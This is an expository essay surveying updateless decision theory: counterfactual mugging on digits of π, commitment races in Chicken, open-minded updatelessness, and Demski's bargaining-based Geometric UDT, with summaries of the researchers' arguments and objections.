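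A commenter answered that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone might start out convinced that God will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that this was important but thought updateless agents were worse off. Evidence can at least weaken a Bayesian's belief in such a God, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving the lizards their full weight however obvious it is that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its designers didn't foresee, and a broad prior will include many strange beings that offer rewards.

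### A digit of π

An agent can be as unsure about a mathematical fact as about a coin toss. In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, with even standing for tails and odd for heads. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit has no reason to favour odd or even, so the calculation is the same as for a fair coin.

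Unlike with a coin toss, though, the agent may be able to compute the digit, and this seems to allow a trick. Suppose the agent hands over $100 only if it computes that the digit is odd, and Omega predicts the agent by running its program. If the digit is odd, the program computes this and offers the money, so Omega awards the prize. If the digit is even, the program computes that, and the agent refuses. The agent can therefore win $10,000 without ever having to pay.

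To prevent this, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit, which is odd, were even. Nesov's Omega finds the part of the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the prize.

A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if the question were whether 0 is odd. The question of what an agent would do if 1 were even seems to have no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega alters the program. Nesov replied that a program gets a digit of π from one identifiable procedure, while the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything the program does. On this view, altering the program is much harder in the second case but is the same kind of operation.

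The problem is easier to define if Omega asks only what the agent would do when *told* that the digit was even. Omega can find out by running the program with that message as its input. But an agent that checks the message will discover that it is false.

Another commenter thought the agent could pay without supposing that mathematics might have been different. When its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or Omega has altered the calculation. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as though it doesn't know the digit. Like the related argument that the agent may be Omega's simulation, this gives no reason to pay if Omega predicts the agent without simulating it.

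### The calculator

Nesov later devised a problem about the difference between working something out and reading the answer off a device. A student must say whether a complicated formula gives an even number. She has no idea, so she uses a calculator that is right 99% of the time. It shows "even", and she writes that down. Omega then asks her what to write on her answer sheet in the worlds where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula.

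Omega should write "odd" in the worlds where the calculator shows "odd", although she is 99% sure that the answer is even and a formula can't have different answers in different worlds. By her prior, those worlds consist of a weight of 0.495 in which the answer is odd and 0.005 in which it is even. A policy of writing whatever each calculator shows is right 99% of the time, compared with only half the time for writing "even" on both sheets.

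A commenter disputed this by imagining that Omega picks a world at random and copies its answer onto the sheets in all the others. The copied answer is then right whenever the chosen world's calculator is right, which is also 99% of the time. The disagreement was about whether Omega might equally have appeared to a student whose calculator showed "odd". In Nesov's problem, Omega appears only when the calculator shows "even", so the student has no reason to let her reading override the readings in other worlds.

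The student can rely on the calculator's reading for her own sheet, but not to decide what should be written in worlds where the calculator showed something else. Nesov asked how far the same is true of conclusions people reach by thinking. Mental arithmetic can also go wrong, which suggests treating it as another calculator. Yet if the student had proved that the answer was even, it would be strange for her to tell Omega to write "odd" in any world.

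### Where should ignorance begin?

An agent that thinks the millionth digit of π is equally likely to be odd or even would want to program itself, before computing the digit, to pay if it is even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) points out that once the program has proved the digit is even, from its point of view it might as well be paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

One argument for paying anyway is that ignorance of mathematics is easy to convert into ignorance of ordinary facts. Suppose a safe contains the result of a coin toss, and an agent can work out the combination by solving a hard arithmetic problem. To the agent, not knowing the toss feels just like not knowing the answer to the problem. If it ought to set aside what it learns by opening the safe, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also set aside the answer.

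A participant in the same discussion replied that in UDT, an observation tells the agent where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, while a proof can change what the agent thinks is in the collection, and with it the value of every policy. UDT wasn't designed for such changes, and the participant tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

An agent that does pay needs to know how much of its knowledge to set aside. It could set aside only the mathematics it didn't know when it first had the chance to commit itself. It then wouldn't have to pay in a case that depended on whether 1 equals 1, since it would never have been unsure enough to make the commitment. But its choice would depend on how quickly it calculates. An agent that had already found the digit by the time it could commit would refuse, while a slower one with the same evidence and values would pay.

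Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) gives a version of the problem with two agents, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. Because of a digit of π, the paperclip maximiser controls a universe that could hold $10^{10}$ paperclips or $10^{20}$ staples. If the digit had been different, the staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could hold $10^{10}$ staples or $10^{20}$ paperclips. Before either knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing that whichever had control would make what the other wanted, so the staple maximiser asks for control. The question is whether agents should accept such reasoning and bargain as though they knew less than they do.

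*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to construct a suitable prior. The prior allowed even inconsistent mathematical theories and scored each one by the probability that it would pass a randomly chosen consistency test. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of π were different. Ten years later, Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still listed this kind of updatelessness among UDT's open problems, and Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

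In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers the need for a prior a drawback of UDT. An evidential decision theorist can advise an agent knowing only its present beliefs, values and options; a causal decision theorist needs causal information as well. An updateless theorist must also supply a prior, which includes deciding which mathematical truths the agent should start with.

### Learning first or committing first

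Updateful agents can have good reason to avoid information. Suppose Omega will let an agent give a binding answer before it learns the digit of π. An updateful agent that answers first agrees to pay and expects to gain $4,950. If it learns the digit first, it will refuse whenever the digit is even, and Omega will predict this and pay it nothing when the digit is odd. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 to avoid learning the digit until it has answered. An updateless agent expects $4,950 in either case, so learning the digit neither harms nor helps it in this decision.

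Yudkowsky argued, in reply to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but thought this did not resolve the main difficulty, which is that the agent must use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on which facts before it has those facts.

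In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies a version in which one driver, Alice, faces an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if she would dare regardless, and dares if she would give way. A "crazy" opponent always dares. The table shows Alice's utilities.

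| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 (the opponent swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 |

If Alice's prior probability of a crazy opponent is $c$, always daring is worth $-10c$ and giving way is worth −1, so she should dare if $c$ is below 1/10. If $c$ is 5%, an updateless Alice keeps driving even when she sees her opponent dare. She can then be certain of a crash, because a normal opponent would have swerved, but by her prior always daring is still worth −0.5, compared with −1 for giving way.

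Suppose both drivers now have the same payoffs, and either can commit to daring before the other has moved. If each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other has already committed, both will commit and crash, though neither has miscalculated given its own prior. In a *commitment race* like this, each driver gains by committing first, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much about the situation.

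They could have seen the danger by thinking longer. But thinking about an opponent can also reveal what the opponent will do, and the opponent can exploit a driver that responds to what it learns. A driver may therefore stop thinking early so that its choice doesn't depend on the other driver's, and then be bound by a decision it made when it knew very little.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence would reliably solve this. Some tasks stay equally hard as an agent improves, so a capable enough agent will manage them, but others get harder as the agent's rivals improve, such as beating a copy of itself at Go. Soto thinks bargaining is more like Go, because better reasoners find new ways to cooperate and also new ways to take a larger share.

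A commenter on Soto's essay suggested conditioning on the results of computations but not on observations. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would have no reason to race to commit before thinking. It would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging decided by a digit of π, which the commenter was willing to accept. An agent that expected many such muggings could find some other way to commit itself to paying.

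Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. The student's calculator is hard to classify because its display is an observation of the result of a computation. Soto worried more that other agents might not follow the same rule and could then exploit those that did. Binding itself by other means doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent must choose its commitments before it has done the thinking.

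### Conceiving of something new

Macé and colleagues concentrate on early policies that go wrong because the agent never thought of a possibility, rather than because it gave the possibility too little weight. Suppose Alice hasn't conceived of crazy opponents. She decides always to dare, expecting every opponent to swerve. Then she sees an opponent dare, and the idea of a crazy opponent occurs to her for the first time.

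A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its policy. This can be disastrous, and sometimes it isn't possible, because the policy may not cover a situation the agent couldn't have described. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of everything it can think of now. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior.

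Alice asks how likely crazy opponents should have seemed before the game. Conditioning would instead have her infer from her opponent's behaviour that the opponent must be crazy. If she decides the probability should have been one half, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 5%, she dares and crashes, as she would have if she had thought of crazy opponents from the start.

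Open-mindedness also lets a normal opponent exploit Alice. The opponent can predict that if it dares, she will think of crazy opponents, revise her prior to one half and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would leave it open to this. Such an Alice always dares, which protects her from normal opponents, but her expected score is −5 under her revised prior. No policy here both prevents exploitation and does best by the revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the one that does best by the revised prior, and accept that opponents will sometimes take advantage of it.

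That preference seems right if Alice trusts her revised prior, but the proposal says little about how she should choose that prior. One suggestion is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same and give some probability to the new one. Critics answer that a new idea can be a reason to change those relative probabilities. An agent may also discover better principles for setting priors, and Macé and colleagues think it should probably be able to revisit its commitments if it does. But more freedom to revise them makes its earlier policy less binding.

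An open-minded agent might choose to stop being open-minded because revising takes too much computation, because it expects future revisions to lead it to beliefs it now rejects, or because other agents respond better to a fixed policy. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to predict, which would make it a more effective threat. The incentives that produce commitment races can therefore also lead an agent to give up open-mindedness.

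### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski wants to go further and let evidence limit how long an agent keeps acting for the benefit of worlds it has ruled out. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

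An agent could avoid this by eventually conditioning on every fact it learns. But before the toss it would still prefer a successor that went on paying, so it would lose reflective stability. Demski has also considered treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will ask five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. If it pays $k$ times, the product is

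$$(500+10{,}000k)(500-100k)$$

which is greatest at $k=2$. The agent pays twice and then stops.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski applies bargaining to an AI system that must learn what humans value. In the example, humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The system will learn which they value within seconds. The table gives each policy's expected utility, first if human values concern only the actual world, and then if they apply equally to what the system would have done in the other world.

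| Policy | Values concern the actual world only | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the updateless system learns what people want and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies, because rainbows are slightly more valuable according to its prior.

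Demski's remedy takes as its default what an updateful system would do, which here is to make whatever humans turn out to value. The system departs from this default only if the result is at least as good by the standard of every hypothesis about human values. Among the policies that qualify, it picks the one with the greatest product of gains over the default. In the example, making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so no trade is possible and the system keeps to the default. The chosen policy still maximises expected utility under some prior. Here that prior gives rainbows a probability of about 0.474, at which all four policies tie, instead of 0.5. Demski calls this prior "fair" and the system's own prior "honest".

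A commenter objected that if people care about both worlds equally, making rainbows is correct, because rainbows give more value for what is given up. Demski replied that this would be so if even odds fully described what people want. If the odds are instead an estimate of definite values that people have but can't yet state, a policy that is sure to respect those values looks better. Demski also acknowledges a more technical flaw in the proposal. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no change can be a gain under both, so the product of gains is always zero and the method can't rank any improvements. A broad set of hypotheses is likely to include such pairs.

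Bargaining also leaves open what the agent should set aside. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in Nesov's original game, paying is worse than the updateful default under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis says that Omega tosses a fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. The division of the prior into hypotheses therefore determines which facts the agent will be updateless about. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability to make this division matter less, but weighting can't reverse the refusal, because any agreement to pay would still be a loss under the tails hypothesis.

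Researchers have made more progress on agents that have no mathematics left to learn. The theorem in Demski's 2025 paper with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport shows that an agent following the original version of UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* explains that the theorem assumes a coherent prior and *logical omniscience*, which means already knowing every mathematical consequence of one's beliefs. The same document replaces omniscience with a weaker condition, under which an agent may fall short of the theorem's assumptions as long as the average shortfall vanishes as it learns. According to Demski's profile from MATS, a research-mentoring programme, he has since given less priority to combining UDT with learning, and now studies when people should trust AI systems, using models of agents that do update.
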